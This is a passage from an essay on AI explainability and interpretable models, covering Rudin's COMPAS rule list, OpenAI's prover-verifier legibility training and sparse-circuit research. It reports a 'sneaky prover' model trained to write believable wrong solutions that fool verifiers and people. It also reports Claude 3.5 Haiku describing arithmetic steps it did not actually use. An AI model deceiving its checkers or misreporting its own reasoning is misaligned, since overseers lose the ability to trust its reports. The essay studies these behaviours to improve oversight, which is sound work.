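Leventi-Peetz, Östreich and colleagues (2021), two of whom work at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, make a similar case in *Scope and Sense of Explainability for AI-Systems*. They argue that rejecting every solution people can't fully follow would waste much of what intelligent systems can do. For example, they doubt that anyone could have convinced a person beforehand that AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol was the right move. They expect explanations to fall behind as systems produce more decisions, and they raise the possibility that a guarantee of very few errors could replace explanations.

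Go is an easy case, because a bad move loses only one game and AlphaGo could prove itself by winning many. Leventi-Peetz and colleagues also weaken their own suggestion by concluding that nobody can safely measure the quality of such systems' predictions under real-world conditions. Without that measurement, nobody can guarantee that the error rate is low. In one of their examples, an image classifier was 57.7% confident that a picture showed a panda. After someone added a small pattern of noise, it was 99% confident that the picture showed a gibbon.

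Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, questions whether giving up opaque models means losing performance. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argued that simple models often do about as well as opaque ones on tabular data, where each column has a clear meaning, such as age or income.

Her best-known example comes from criminal justice. Some American courts use a program called COMPAS to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Its maker keeps the formula secret, and it can draw on more than 130 pieces of information. Rudin and her colleagues trained a program on records from Broward County in Florida to find a short list of rules predicting whether someone would be arrested again within two years. It found these:

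- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

This list was about as accurate as COMPAS on the same data, and more complicated machine-learning methods did no better. The list is also a complete explanation, in Yampolskiy's sense, of every prediction it makes. A 22-year-old with two prior offences can see which rule applies and check the record for data-entry mistakes. Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York with a nearly perfect record of rehabilitation, was refused parole after someone filled in part of his COMPAS form incorrectly, and he struggled to show what difference the error had made.

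People can also object to rules they can read. Anyone reading the list can see that it treats a man of 19 as a risk because of his age and sex, which many would think wrong.

Rudin explains results like this by arguing that, on many problems, a large number of different models are about equally accurate. If there are enough of them, at least one is likely to be simple. The pneumonia data fit this pattern. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a readable model that adds up a separate curve for each factor, plus a few for pairs of factors. It was slightly more accurate than a leading opaque method, and because they could see the curve for asthma, they could remove it.

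However, the Florida example is weaker evidence than it looks. COMPAS is a black box because it is secret, not necessarily because it is complex. All of these methods are also right only about two-thirds of the time, which suggests that the records contain little that a more complex model could use.

Images and language are much harder cases. Hendrycks and Hiscott quote Geoffrey Hinton's remark that if there were simple rules for recognising a pedestrian in an image, it "would have been a solved problem ages ago". Rudin's group has built image classifiers that support each answer with similar parts of training images, such as the head of a known species that matches the head of the bird being classified. But parts of those classifiers are still ordinary neural networks, and no equivalent exists for a system that answers questions on any subject.

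Her argument is therefore strongest for decisions that already raise legal concerns, such as loans, bail and parole. An opaque model for these decisions should have to perform meaningfully better than the best simple one. But the systems Yampolskiy fears do things that no list of rules can do, so banning opaque models would mean not building those systems.

### Train systems to be legible

Developers can also keep the neural network but train it to be easier to follow. In 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Yining Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with school maths problems. They first found that training a model only to get the right answer made its solutions harder to check, and people with little time made nearly twice as many mistakes in judging them.

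They then set up a game between three models. A small "verifier" learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A "helpful prover" earned rewards for correct solutions that the verifier rated as likely to be correct, while a "sneaky prover" earned rewards for wrong solutions that the verifier rated the same way. After each round, the researchers trained the verifier on the new solutions, including the deceptive ones, and repeated the game. The helpful prover learned to write solutions that the verifier could follow, and people also found them easier to judge.

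The model's accuracy improved only about half as much with this training as it did with training for correct answers alone. The sneaky prover is also a warning. As training went on, it learned to produce the kind of believable lies that Yampolskiy had feared, and people got worse at spotting its errors.

The method also requires someone to know the right answers during training. It teaches models to write solutions that people can check, but these don't necessarily reveal how the models found the answers. When Claude 3.5 Haiku explained how it had added two numbers, the steps it gave were easy to check, but they weren't the ones it had used.

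An ordinary network is hard to follow in large part because each neuron connects to thousands of others. In 2025 another OpenAI team, Leo Gao and colleagues, changed the network itself by training language models on computer code with nearly all the weights forced to zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights, as few as one in a thousand. With so few connections, training favored models that kept separate jobs in separate parts of the network.

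It worked on simple tasks. In Python, a programmer can put text in single or double quotation marks, but the closing mark must match the opening one. The team found the small group of parts that chose the matching mark in one of their models. Two neurons in the first layer detected a quotation mark and its type, and an attention step ten layers later copied the type from the opening mark to the end. The model could still do the task when the researchers removed everything else, but it failed when they removed these few connections. On average, the circuits in their sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability.

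The researchers estimated that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. If an ordinary model cost $100 million to train, its sparse equivalent would cost $10 billion to $100 billion, and running it would cost 100 to 1,000 times as much. They also found it hard to keep sparse models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, while leading models have many billions.

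Gao and colleagues suggest two ways to limit the extra computation that sparse models need. Developers could build sparse models only for narrow but important jobs, or they could train a sparse model alongside an existing one, with links that translate between the two, so that the readable sparse model helps to explain the existing one. The second option would take much less computation than replacing large models with sparse ones, but researchers would have to show that the sparse model works in the same way as the model it is supposed to explain.
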